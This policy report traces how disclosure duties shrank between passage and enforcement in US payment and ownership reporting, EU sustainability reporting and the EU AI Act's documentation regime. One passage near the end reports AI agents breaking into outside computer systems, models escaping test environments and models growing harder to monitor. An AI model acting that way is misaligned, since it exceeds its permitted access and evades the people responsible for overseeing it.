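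Reporting also cost less than expected. Four large companies under the European rules (BASF, Eni, Total and Tullow Oil) gave figures averaging about $240,000 a year. In 2016 the SEC had expected between $225,000 and $1.4 million for a company with fixed costs. The SEC estimated that 237 companies would bear the full cost of the 2020 rule. At the four-company average, they would pay about $57 million a year in total (237 × $240,000). If the 252 exempt companies also had to report at that cost, the total would be about $117 million, a fifth of the $591 million Congress heard about. These are rough figures from very few companies. In a British study with fifteen respondents, total costs for a large company ran as high as $2.3 million, and most of the companies did not track what they spent.

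The benefits are also uncertain. Campaigners described cases in Ghana, Indonesia and Mozambique in which citizens used European reports to hold companies and governments to account. Academic studies, most of them on the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, reach different conclusions. One found that the initiative reduced corruption in Zambia, and another found that the first sixteen countries to meet its standard did no better than others. Experience abroad is stronger evidence against the predicted harm than for the hoped-for fall in corruption.

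The SEC accepts reports prepared under European, British, Norwegian and Canadian laws, and it estimated that 177 companies were already subject to them. Those companies can submit figures for each contract, while a company subject only to the SEC's rules may give one total for a whole province. As a result, Americans may be able to read more detail about some companies than others.

The first American reports were due on 26 September 2024 for companies whose financial year ends in December, according to Covington's *First Resource Extraction Payment Disclosures Due by September 26, 2024* (2024). EarthRights, one of the groups that had campaigned for the reports, said they took 14 years of work. Under the 2012 rule, the first reports would have arrived in 2014. The 2020 rule does not require reports for the missing years, so the public lost about ten annual reports from each company. In 2024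 Senator Benjamin Cardin, a sponsor of the original section, introduced the *1504 Modernization Act* in the U.S. Senate to amend that section, but the bill did not become law.

### The Corporate Transparency Act

Section 1504 ended up requiring less detail and leaving out many small companies, but the Corporate Transparency Act, which became law on 1 January 2021, lost nearly all the companies it covered. In most US states a person can set up a company without naming its real owners, and criminals use such companies to hide money. As passed, the Act requires corporations, limited liability companies and similar entities to tell the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, who owns or controls them. The reports go into a closed database for law enforcement, and banks can see some of them with the customer's consent. Because the public cannot read the reports,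 the value of the duty depends on who must report and how honestly they do so.

Congress exempted 23 kinds of entity, mainly larger companies with staff and an office in the United States and entities that other regulators already supervise. It also let the Treasury secretary exempt others if the attorney general and the homeland security secretary agree. The Treasury secretary must find that reports from those entities would neither serve the public interest nor be highly useful to law enforcement.

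FinCEN finished its rule in September 2022, and the rule took effect on 1 January 2024. FinCEN estimated that 32.6 million existing companies would have to report, and that a company with a simple structure would spend about $85 on its first report. Existing companies had a year to file. Weeks before that deadline, a judge in Texas blocked the reporting duty nationwide. Higher courts then lifted, restored and again lifted such orders until late February 2025. FinCEN set a new deadline of 21 March, but on 2 March the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the duty against US citizens or domestic companies.

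On the day of the deadline, FinCEN issued an interim final rule, a type of rule that takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. The rule exempted every company formed in the United States. Only companies formed under foreign law and registered to do business in a US state still have to report, and they need not name owners who are US citizens or residents. FinCEN's estimate of the number of reporting companies fell from 32.6 million to about 12,000.

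The 2022 rule did burden many people who had nothing to hide. Most of the 32.6 million companies it covered were small businesses, and FinCEN had estimated the total cost at about $22.7 billion in the first year. The bureau also pointed out that banks already ask many companies who owns them when they open an account. But a narrower exemption could have covered, for example, only companies with employees and a record of paying tax. The remaining duty is also easy to avoid, because someone who wants to hide money can form a company in Delaware instead of registering a foreign one.

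Congress said it passed the Act because more than two million companies form under state law each year and the states rarely ask who owns them. Exempting all of those companies removes the main subject of the law. Congress did let the Treasury secretary exempt classes of companies, so this may be lawful erosion of the kind described in the first section. It is for the courts to decide whether that power extends to almost everyone the Act covers.

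In December 2025 a federal appeals court in Atlanta upheld the Act as constitutional, overturning a ruling for a small-business group that had challenged it. The decision did not restore the reporting requirement. FinCEN's exemption had taken effect on 26 March 2025 under an interim rule, without the final rule the agency had promised.

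## Why did Europe cut company sustainability reporting before most companies had reported?

FinCEN exempted almost every company from the Corporate Transparency Act through an agency rule, while in the EU, Parliament and the Council cut back their own reporting law. In December 2022 they required tens of thousands of companies to publish yearly reports on their social and environmental effects. In April 2025 they postponed the duty for nearly all the companies that had not yet started reporting, and in February 2026 they exempted most of those companies.

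### What the 2022 law required

The law is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2464 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), usually called the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive. Companies it covers must include a sustainability statement in their yearly management report and have an auditor check the statement. It covers subjects such as climate, pollution, water, the company's own staff, its suppliers' workers and bribery. Legislators expected the main readers to be investors, who want to know the risks, and campaign groups and trade unions, which want to hold companies to account.

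A 2014 directive already required simpler reports from listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees. The Commission reviewed it in 2021 and found that many companies left out important facts and that readers had trouble comparing or trusting the rest. The 2022 directive therefore covered all large companies, listed or not, and every listed company except the very smallest. This raised the number of companies covered from about 11,700 to around 50,000, according to *NFRD requirements extending to non-public companies in 2025*, a summary by the data vendor Exerica.

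Companies were to start in stages, with each report appearing the year after the one it describes.

| Companies | First year to report on, 2022 law | After the postponement of April 2025 | After the omnibus of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees (the "first wave") | 2024 | 2024 | From 2027, only those above the new thresholds |
| Other large companies | 2025 | 2027 | 2027, only those above the new thresholds |
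| Smaller listed companies | 2026, or 2028 if they opted out | 2028 | Exempt |
| Non-EU companies with high sales in the EU | 2028 | 2028 | 2028, with a higher sales threshold |

### Materiality as a filter

The directive left the contents of the reports to standards, which the Commission would adopt by delegated act on the advice of EFRAG. EFRAG, an advisory body funded mostly by the EU, brings together companies, investors, auditors, unions and campaign groups. After a public consultation, it cut the number of requirements in its first drafts by nearly half. It then delivered twelve draft standards in November 2022 (EFRAG, 2022).

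EFRAG wanted every company to report general facts about itself, everything in the climate standard, some figures on its own staff, and the data points (single figures or statements) that banks and investment funds need for their own compulsory reports. Companies would report the rest only if it was material, meaning important enough in their case. When the Commission adopted the standards on 31 July 2023, it kept only the general facts compulsory for everyone (European Commission, *Questions and Answers on the Adoption of European Sustainability Reporting Standards*, 2023).

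A subject is material if the company significantly affects people or the environment, or if the subject could significantly affect the company's finances. Suppose a brewery with 1,500 employees takes its water from a river in a dry region. Farmers downstream get less water, and a drought could stop the brewing. Either reason is enough to require the brewery to report under the water standard. The brewery also burns gas to heat its kettles, but decides that its emissions are too small to matter. EFRAG's draft would have required it to publish them anyway. Under the adopted standards, it can leave them out if it explains in detail why climate change is not material to it. It can leave out other subjects it considers immaterial without explanation.

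The materiality filter makes sense in principle, since a software company has little to report about fishing grounds. But it is harder to check than a threshold. Anyone who knows the power demand of a data centre's IT equipment can tell whether it exceeds 500 kilowatts, whereas materiality depends on the company's own judgment. The auditor examines how the company reached that judgment. If a brewery's report has no water figure, a reader cannot tell whether the brewery uses little water or was wrong to treat its water use as immaterial.

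A company's mistakes can also spread to other reports. The Commission lets investment funds count a figure as zero in their own totals if the company calls it "not material". If a brewery wrongly leaves out its emissions as not material, a fund that owns its shares can count those emissions as zero.

The Commission also made some compulsory data points voluntary, such as plans to protect biodiversity and certain figures on agency workers. Its June 2023 slides, in EFRAG's *European Sustainability Reporting Standards* (2023), list the number of confirmed bribery cases among these data points. The slides mention the war in Ukraine, the difficult economy and a promise to cut reporting requirements by 25%. Companies with fewer than 750 employees got one or two extra years to report on several subjects. The consultation led to one stricter rule. The June draft would have let a company omit climate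 reporting without giving a reason, but the final text requires a detailed explanation.

Compared with the expert draft, the filter removed most of the reports' fixed core. That draft is a better baseline than the directive, whose duty is very open. The directive asks for the information "necessary to understand" a company's effects and risks, and a company that omits irrelevant figures still provides that, so the filter is hard to call erosion by that measure. Eurosif (2023), an association for sustainable investment, said on the day of adoption that it was disappointed by the change.

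### Postponement first, exemption later

The Commission proposed the omnibus on 26 February 2025, when many first-wave companies had not yet published their first report. It was the first in a series of omnibus proposals that later included changes to the AI Act.

Parliament and the Council dealt with the reporting dates first. They passed *Directive (EU) 2025/794 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) in less than seven weeks, on 14 April. It gave companies due to report on 2025 or 2026 two more years, to spare them "unnecessary and avoidable costs" (quoted in EU Monitor) while legislators rewrote the rules. The EPA used similar reasoning when it delayed the PFAS reports until it had settled who would be exempt. Such a delay is reasonable if the exemptions are likely to pass, but it means that legislators decide on them without seeing what the reports would have contained.

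In July 2025, the Commission gave first-wave companies a smaller concession. For 2025 and 2026, they could keep omitting some information they could leave out for 2024, such as the expected financial effects of certain risks, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission adopts “quick fix” for companies already conducting corporate sustainability reporting*.

Negotiators agreed on the rest of the omnibus on 9 December 2025, according to JD Supra's *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal*. The Council gave final approval to *Directive (EU) 2026/470 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) on 24 February 2026. The directive entered into force on 18 March, and member states have until 19 March 2027 to write it into national law, according to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*.

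Before the omnibus, a company counted as large if it met two of three tests: 250 employees, €50 million in turnover and €25 million in assets (Eubelius, *Omnibus I package*). The Commission proposed to cover only companies with more than 1,000 employees that also passed one of the two financial tests, according to *Omnibus package*, a summary by Luxembourg's financial regulator, the CSSF. The legislators narrowed the duty further, so a company now has to report only if it has more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million, nine times the turnover in the proposal.

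The Commission expected its proposal to exempt about 80% of the 50,000 companies, leaving about 10,000. The final thresholds cover fewer, but the directive gives no number.

Legislators justified the new scope by arguing that the largest companies have the greatest effects and can best afford to report. That is broadly true, but requiring companies to meet both an employee and a turnover threshold exempts some that have large effects. The rule exempts an oil trader with 400 employees and a turnover of €5 billion, as well as a cleaning company with 5,000 employees and a turnover of €300 million, whose treatment of its staff affects more people than many reporting companies employ.

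First-wave companies below the thresholds no longer have to report from 2027, and member states may also exempt them for 2025 and 2026. Some may therefore have stopped after one report.

As with the smaller companies, legislators delayed the standards for particular industries and then dropped them. In 2022 EFRAG planned to write these standards for ten sectors, including mining, oil and gas, and textiles. Legislators postponed them by two years, to June 2026, as Arendt's *Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive* notes. The omnibus then removed the Commission's power to adopt them, along with a plan for a more thorough type of audit.

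The omnibus also lets companies omit information that would seriously harm their commercial position if published, but under much stricter conditions than those in the secrecy clause for data centres. The company must find that it cannot publish the information in another form, such as a total. It must still give a fair picture of its main risks and effects, tell readers that it used the exemption, and reconsider the omission every year. For trade secrets, the company only has to disclose that it used the exemption and review it yearly.

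Suppliers with up to 1,000 employees can now refuse requests for sustainability information that go beyond a short voluntary standard, and a contract cannot override that right. Large companies may fill the gaps with estimates. Their reports may then be less exact about their suppliers, where the risk of child labour or illegal dumping is often highest.

### Fewer data points for those that remain

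The European Commission adopted revised standards on 3 July 2026 in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026). EFRAG had advised cutting the compulsory data points by 61%. The adopted version cuts them by more than 60%, and all data points, including the voluntary ones, by more than 70%, according to *The European Commission has adopted revised sustainability reporting standards* by PANA, Poland's audit regulator. XBRL's *Revised ESRS become law* reports that the standards have since appeared in the Official Journal and are due to enter into force on 10 November 2026. Companies must use them for financial years from 2027 and may use them for 2026.

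If a fifth of the companies remain and each has about two fifths of the compulsory data points, the two cuts together leave about 8% of the original total (0.20 × 0.39), and less under the final thresholds. This calculation overstates the practical loss, because companies could omit data points that were not material to them and so would never have filed every one. The remaining companies are also the largest, so the share of economic activity that the reports cover will have fallen much less than the number of companies.

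The Commission also tightened the rule on information that is not material. Under EFRAG's text, a company "is not required to" report it, but the adopted text states that a company "shall not" do so, apart from a few exceptions. The change is meant to shorten reports, since legislators worried that auditors were encouraging companies to include too much. A cautious company now has a reason to leave out a figure when it is unsure whether the figure is material, whereas previously it had a good reason to publish it.

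Most of the Commission's other changes to EFRAG's advice also reduce what companies report. Asset managers can leave out investments they manage for clients, and companies report only substantiated and verified human rights incidents. One change increases reporting by requiring a company that publishes a climate plan to disclose if its targets are not compatible with limiting warming to 1.5°C.

### What the first reports cost, and what they were worth

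The main argument for the cuts is cost. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness called the sustainability reporting framework "a major source of regulatory burden", and legislators cited the report in the omnibus. EFRAG estimated that its revised standards would save companies 34% of their reporting costs from 2027 to 2031, or €3.7 billion, which implies a cost of roughly €11 billion without the revision (3.7 ÷ 0.34). Including suppliers' savings, the total would be €4.7 billion. These figures assume the Commission's proposed thresholds and EFRAG's draft, so the final savings will differ.

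By these estimates, a company that drops 61% of its compulsory data points still pays about 66% of the cost. Much of the expense seems to come from work that shrinks little when there are fewer data points to report, such as deciding what is material and having the report audited. If so, shortening the standards gives a medium-sized company only modest relief, which is a fair argument for exempting it altogether.

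Duplication is a less clear argument for the cuts. In 2022 legislators expected common standards to reduce the many separate questionnaires that companies received. By 2026 they had concluded that reporting companies were sending small suppliers disproportionate requests. The suppliers' new right to refuse should help, but it covers only requests made for reports under the directive. Banks assessing loans and customers checking their supply chains for abuses can still ask for information. A company with 600 employees that no longer has to publish a report may receive more of these requests.

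The first wave of reporting provided evidence on how the standards worked, but much less on how useful the reports were. EFRAG compared companies' statements for 2024, interviewed companies and studied the questions they had sent in. Companies complained about how auditors did their work, and the revised standards are meant to stop companies spending too much on deciding what is material. EFRAG found the benefits to readers hard to quantify and described them mainly in words. It concluded that the revision would not significantly affect readers. If that is right, the 2023 standards required a good deal of information that hardly anyone needed.

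That conclusion applies to the shorter standards but not to the exemptions. EFRAG's analysis compared the old and new standards for companies that would still report, so it did not measure what readers lose when some 40,000 other companies do not report. The EPA's analysis of the toxic release forms had a similar gap.

In an opinion of May 2025, the European Central Bank (ECB) supported simpler rules but warned that covering far fewer companies would leave it and the banks with less data on sustainability risks. The 2022 directive cites warnings from the ECB and others that investors who overlook these risks, especially climate risks, could together threaten financial stability. Banks lend to many unlisted companies with a few hundred employees, which rarely publish such data unless required. These companies can still report voluntarily, but those with the worst figures have the least reason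 to do so.

In November 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared the omnibus. The Commission had treated it as urgent and departed from its own rules on preparing laws without properly justifying this. The finding does not affect the law's validity. Parliament and the Council debated the thresholds for most of a year and voted on them in public, so this cut has a stronger democratic basis than the secrecy clause the Commission added to the data centre rules.

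The Commission must report by 30 April 2031 on whether to extend the duty again, in particular to large companies below the new thresholds. By then the companies still covered should have published several years of reports, but the Commission will have little information about the exempt ones beyond what they chose to publish.

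## How did the EU turn the AI Act's duty to document models into forms and codes?

The omnibus proposals that shrank sustainability reporting reached the AI Act in July 2026, but legislators did not change its documentation duties for general-purpose models. The details of those duties come from three texts that the Commission published in July 2025: a code of practice on 10 July, guidelines on 18 July and a template on 24 July. None of them needed a vote in Parliament or the Council. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply.

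### What the Act asks for, and who may read it

The current text of the Act, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, gives every provider of a general-purpose model four duties. A provider is the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market.

A provider of a general-purpose AI model must write technical documentation covering how it trained and tested the model. This includes the model's architecture and number of parameters, the values set during training, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*. The provider must also give information to firms that build the model into their own products. The European Union's *Annex XII* (2024) lists this information, which includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policies and release date. The provider's other two duties are to adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and to publish a summary of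 the training content.

Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations, have further duties. They must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

| Duty in the Act | Where the detail is | Who may read the result |
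|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Annex to the Act; the code's documentation form | The AI Office and national authorities, if they ask |
| Information for firms that build on the model | Annex to the Act; the same form | Those firms |
| Copyright policy | The code's copyright chapter | The Act names no reader |
| Summary of training content | The AI Office's template | Everyone |
| Risk assessment (systemic risk only) | The code's model report | The AI Office; sometimes the public, in summary |

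The public has a right to only one of these documents. Parliament and the Council chose this secrecy themselves, so it is part of the baseline, whereas in the data centre case the Commission added secrecy to a law that called for publication. The secrecy also covers the energy used in training, which researchers on AI's footprint would like to know.

Technical documentation is also an unusual kind of report because the provider sends it only on request. If the AI Office never asks for it, a company can keep sparse documentation for years without anyone outside the company noticing.

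The Act exempts open-source models from the first two duties unless they carry systemic risk. Their developers must publish the parameters and information on architecture and use, so outsiders can examine the models directly. But outsiders can't learn from a model how its developer tested it, which the waived documentation would have covered.

### The guidelines: who is a provider?

The Act defines a general-purpose model by what it can do and sets no minimum size. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, a model generally counts if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language. Models above that threshold that can turn text into images or video generally count too. The Commission had suggested a threshold of 10^22, a tenth as high, when it consulted on the guidelines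 in April 2025.

The final threshold excludes some small models that the April proposal would have covered. For example, a model with a billion parameters trained on five trillion tokens (words or parts of words) needs about 3 × 10^22 operations, using the common estimate of six operations per parameter per token (6 × 10^9 × 5 × 10^12). Yet the Act's preamble mentions a billion parameters as a sign that a model is general enough to be covered.

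The guidelines are not binding, and a smaller model can still count if it is exceptionally capable. The Act contains no number, so the Commission was filling a gap, but its choice releases more developers from the duty.

Many firms adapt other companies' models. Under the guidelines, such a firm becomes a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If the original took 3 × 10^24 operations, the firm would have to use more than 10^24, which few would do. This threshold spares thousands of small businesses from documenting a model they did not build, but it is a poor guide to risk because removing a model's safety training can take a tiny fraction of the original effort.

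### The training summary

The Act requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary of training content, based on a template that the AI Office must supply. Authors and publishers wanted to know whether a developer had used their works, but developers regarded their choice of data as a trade secret. The Act's preamble leans towards a compromise, a summary that is comprehensive in scope but not technically detailed.

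Under the template, developers name the large public datasets they used and describe in general terms any licensed data, user data and data generated by other AI models. For text collected from the web, they list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies may list the top 5%, or 1,000 domains if that is fewer.

A developer that has collected text from two million domains must therefore name 200,000 of them. The list will probably include a newspaper's website but not a photographer's small one, so the photographer cannot tell from the summary whether the developer used the site.

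The size figures are coarser still. A developer states whether its training text came to less than a billion tokens, between a billion and ten trillion, or more than ten trillion, so the top of the middle range is ten thousand times the bottom.

The template is hard to measure against the Act because "sufficiently detailed" has no fixed meaning. It gives the public more information than most developers had offered before, and readers can compare companies because they all use the same template. A rights holder who needs to know whether a particular work was used still has to ask the developer or sue.

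### The documentation form and the model report

The European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code's three chapters. The transparency chapter contains the Model Documentation Form, which covers the first two duties in the Act and lets a company record everything in one place. The form marks each item for the AI Office, national authorities or firms that build on the model. Signatories promise to answer requests from those firms within 14 days, a deadline that is not in the Act. The chapter encourages signatories to consider publishing some of the information but does not require it.

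The safety and security chapter in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs the code writes a general safety framework and then a report on each of these models. It sends the report to the AI Office by the time it releases the model, or in some cases up to 15 working days later. The report describes the model, explains how the company identified and tested its risks, and gives the company's reasons for judging the release acceptable. The company updates the report when the risks change materially.

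The code is more demanding than the Act on timing, because signatories submit the report without being asked, whereas under the Act the AI Office has to request the documentation. The public gets much less access. Signatories publish a summary of the framework and the report only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive details.

### How the code changed between drafts

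The Commission appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025 (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #26*, 2025). The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025, but the final text came ten weeks late, 23 days before the duties started.

The March draft, the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), had 18 commitments, 16 of them for models with systemic risk. The final text has 12, but the drafters merged several commitments, so the lower count means little. A better sign of loosening is that the March draft dropped the performance indicators, which would have given officials something concrete to check. The drafters said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead.

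The first two drafts of the code included large-scale discrimination among the risks that every signatory must assess. The third draft moved it to a list of risks that companies might consider and kept four on the compulsory list. Several members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested. The final text keeps the same four, which ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The code also requires companies to look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and to assess those they find.

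Discrimination was therefore partly restored, but each company judges whether to cover it, much like the materiality filter in sustainability reporting. If a model report omits discrimination, the AI Office has to examine how the company reached that decision.

Leaving discrimination off the fixed list is a loss compared with the early drafts, but it is harder to criticize under the Act. The Act defines systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Small models discriminate too, so discrimination is arguably not specific to those capabilities. But the definition also covers harm to fundamental rights, and a model that millions of people use can discriminate on a scale that a small one can't.

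**External evaluation.** The drafts required outside experts to test models, in addition to companies' own testing. There was talk of removing this requirement during the negotiations, but Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) notes that the final code kept it. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) sets out two exceptions. A company may skip outside evaluators if it has shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or if it can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts.

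Evaluators must get adequate access, for example to versions of the model with the fewest safeguards. Few organisations can do this work, so companies could end up using the second exception often, but only if they have first searched for evaluators.

**Copyright.** The third draft of the code would have required signatories to try to find out how other companies had collected the datasets they supplied, in particular whether their crawlers had obeyed robots.txt, the file a website uses to tell crawlers to stay away. The final code drops this measure and covers the data signatories collect themselves. They must respect robots.txt, must not break through paywalls, and must avoid sites that courts or authorities in Europe have recognised as persistent pirates. They must also take steps to stop their models from reproducing protected works and accept complaints from rights holders.

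This is the clearest erosion of the three by the first section's test. The Act requires companies to have a policy for identifying and respecting rights holders' reservations, whoever did the copying. A company could fully comply with the copyright chapter without ever asking where a purchased dataset came from. Copyright law still applies, but rights holders would have to enforce it in court.

### Who had the drafters' ear

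In *Coded for Privileged Access*, published in April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, argue that large technology companies weakened the code. They quote a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The next draft, in March, dropped the indicators and moved discrimination.

According to findings that Kroet summarised in the Euronews article *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, about 1,000 participants could comment on the drafts, but model providers, including 15 US companies, also had dedicated workshops with the experts in charge. Campaign groups, publishers and small businesses were mostly limited to voting with emojis on questions in an online tool. A Commission spokesman replied that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity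 through the same channels.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* is hard to reconcile with that answer. It lists the channels for feedback as a survey, working group meetings and "provider workshops", and only providers could attend the workshops. There was a reasonable case for holding them, since developers know how their models work and would have to carry out the measures. The Commission could have defended the workshops on that ground instead of denying that it treated participants differently.

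The European Writers' Council also called the process flawed in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025). Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025) later reported that the two campaign groups were taking a complaint to the European Ombudsman about conflicts of interest at consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting. In June, Nemitz and Oueslati's *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) argued that a few leading US companies were getting privileged access in the final weeks, when no further public draft was due. According to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), some participants praised the process as inclusive, while others found it too fast and too technical to follow.

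Unequal access is well established, but its effect is less certain. Two of the three changes went the way companies wanted. The third, on external evaluation, did not, even though that is probably the most intrusive measure in the code. No one has traced a particular sentence in the code to a particular company, as Schmidt and Joyner did for the data centre rules.

### Did the code ask for too much?

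Industry and some lawyers made the opposite complaint, that the experts had used a voluntary code to add duties legislators never passed. Meta refused to sign the final text in July 2025, saying it went far beyond the Act. The US government's mission to the EU had also written to the Commission to oppose the code.

They have a point about external evaluation. The Act requires providers to evaluate their models, but its preamble accepts internal or independent testing, and no provision requires outside testers. The model report is a similar addition, because the Act requires documentation but not a report for every release.

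The Commission's defenders can answer that companies need not follow the code, since Article 53 lets them show "alternative adequate means of compliance" instead. The code is also meant to reflect the state of the art in testing, which the Act requires, and one would expect the best current practice to include some independent checks.

The choice to sign isn't entirely free, though, because a company outside the code has to persuade the AI Office that its own method is good enough. According to EUbusiness, the Office also planned to work closely in the first year with providers, "in particular" those who had signed. A company might sign measures it considers excessive to get an easier relationship with its regulator. This is a fair complaint, and signing offers the same comfort where the code's measures fall short of the Act, as they do on purchased datasets.

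The two complaints are compatible because the code goes further than the Act on outside testing and the timing of reports, but less far on data that companies buy.

### What the 2026 omnibus changed

The European Commission proposed changes to the AI Act on 19 November 2025. The resulting *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before much of the Act was due to apply, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports. Most of the Omnibus concerns "high-risk" AI systems, which are systems for sensitive uses, such as choosing job applicants, or parts of regulated products, such as medical devices.

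| Subject | The Act as passed in 2024 | After the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation of general-purpose models | Applies from August 2025 | No change |
| Documentation and other duties for sensitive uses | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| The same for regulated products | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| Public register: systems that a provider considers not high-risk after all | Entry includes the provider's reasons and the countries of sale | Entry stays, without those two items |
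| Plan for monitoring a high-risk system after sale | Binding template | Guidance with a voluntary template, by September 2027 |
| Codes of practice | Commission could approve a code and make it valid across the EU | Commission only publishes its assessment |

Legislators justified the postponement on the grounds that the technical standards were late and some countries had not yet set up their authorities. This was a better reason than most given for the delays in earlier cases, because companies did not know what form their documentation should take. Still, authorities will lack the files for sensitive uses for another 16 months. Unlike the PFAS report, these files do not have to cover the missed period, and a system already on sale by the new date is exempt from the duty until its design changes significantly.

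The cut to the register saves companies little work but removes useful information from public view. Suppose a company sells software that sorts job applications and decides that the high-risk rules don't apply because the software only does a minor preparatory task. It must still enter the system in the public database and state which exception it relies on, but it no longer has to explain why. It must also still write the full assessment and give it to an authority on request, so the change only spares it from writing a short summary. A rejected applicant who wants to challenge the company's reasoning loses the only public account of it.

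This was a compromise. The Commission had proposed abolishing registration of such systems, but Parliament and the Council kept it as "crucial" for public accountability.

The omnibus also extends a simplified documentation form for high-risk systems, already available to small businesses, to companies with up to about 750 employees. The Commission gains a new power to limit duties by delegated act where product safety laws already give equivalent protection, provided the overall level of protection does not fall. The effect will depend on how strictly the Commission interprets "equivalent".

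Legislators removed the Commission's power to approve codes because codes have "limited legal effect". The Commission can therefore no longer use approval to bind companies that did not sign the model code. It can still write common rules if it finds a code inadequate, but that finding is harder to make about its own code.

Some changes strengthened enforcement. The AI Office can now inspect premises and fine companies over AI systems that they build on their own models, and it must publish these decisions and name the company. The omnibus also requires the EU to give the Office adequate resources.

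According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU*, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl attribute the wider package of digital proposals largely to lobbying by technology companies. If they are right, the companies did not use it to reduce what they document about general-purpose models, perhaps because the code had already settled the details.

### Labels for AI-generated content

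Another code covers the duty to mark AI-generated images, sound, video and text. The Act doesn't specify a technique, so the code's first draft is the useful baseline for judging later changes. Agence Europe's *European Commission eases transparency obligations for AI model providers* reports that the second draft, which the Commission published on 5 March 2026, eased the obligations on model providers. More than 180 organisations had signed the final code by early August. The omnibus gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks, four months longer than the Act had allowed. The marks are for viewers and content-checking software, and give regulators no information about how a company built its model.

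### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, examine models, order changes and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission began enforcement with an evaluation unit of 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). It can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, a tool for whistleblowers, and a channel for firms that build on a model and suspect its provider of breaking the rules, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

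The lawyer Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one. The Office was now asking to see documentation that companies had previously only had to keep ready.

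The requests matched the gaps in the earlier texts fairly closely. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the Office wanted to know how companies prevent the theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Office also wrote to companies that had not published the training summary or had ignored informal questions about copyright. Many had supplied only sketchy summaries, or none. A company that does not answer gets a second request and can then be fined.

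In September, after AI agents from leading laboratories had broken into outside computer systems, a Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). By October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. The duties apply to models on the market, which may not include a model still in testing. In November the Commission sent both companies further questions, including about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

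An open letter that month, which Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about their own models. Three non-profit organisations, joined by two members of Parliament and several researchers, asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. European chemical regulators had the same problem with REACH, where they could easily check whether a file was complete but not whether it was truthful.

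## What changed in US frontier AI reporting laws between passage and enforcement?

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the US Commerce Department about any AI model they were training, or planned to train, with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their reports, which went only to officials, had to cover the training, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and the results of safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that the government uses to collect information from industry for national defence.

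In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reports regular. Each quarter, a company would notify the bureau if it was training a model covered by the rule or planned to start within six months, and would then have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. The bureau had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office.

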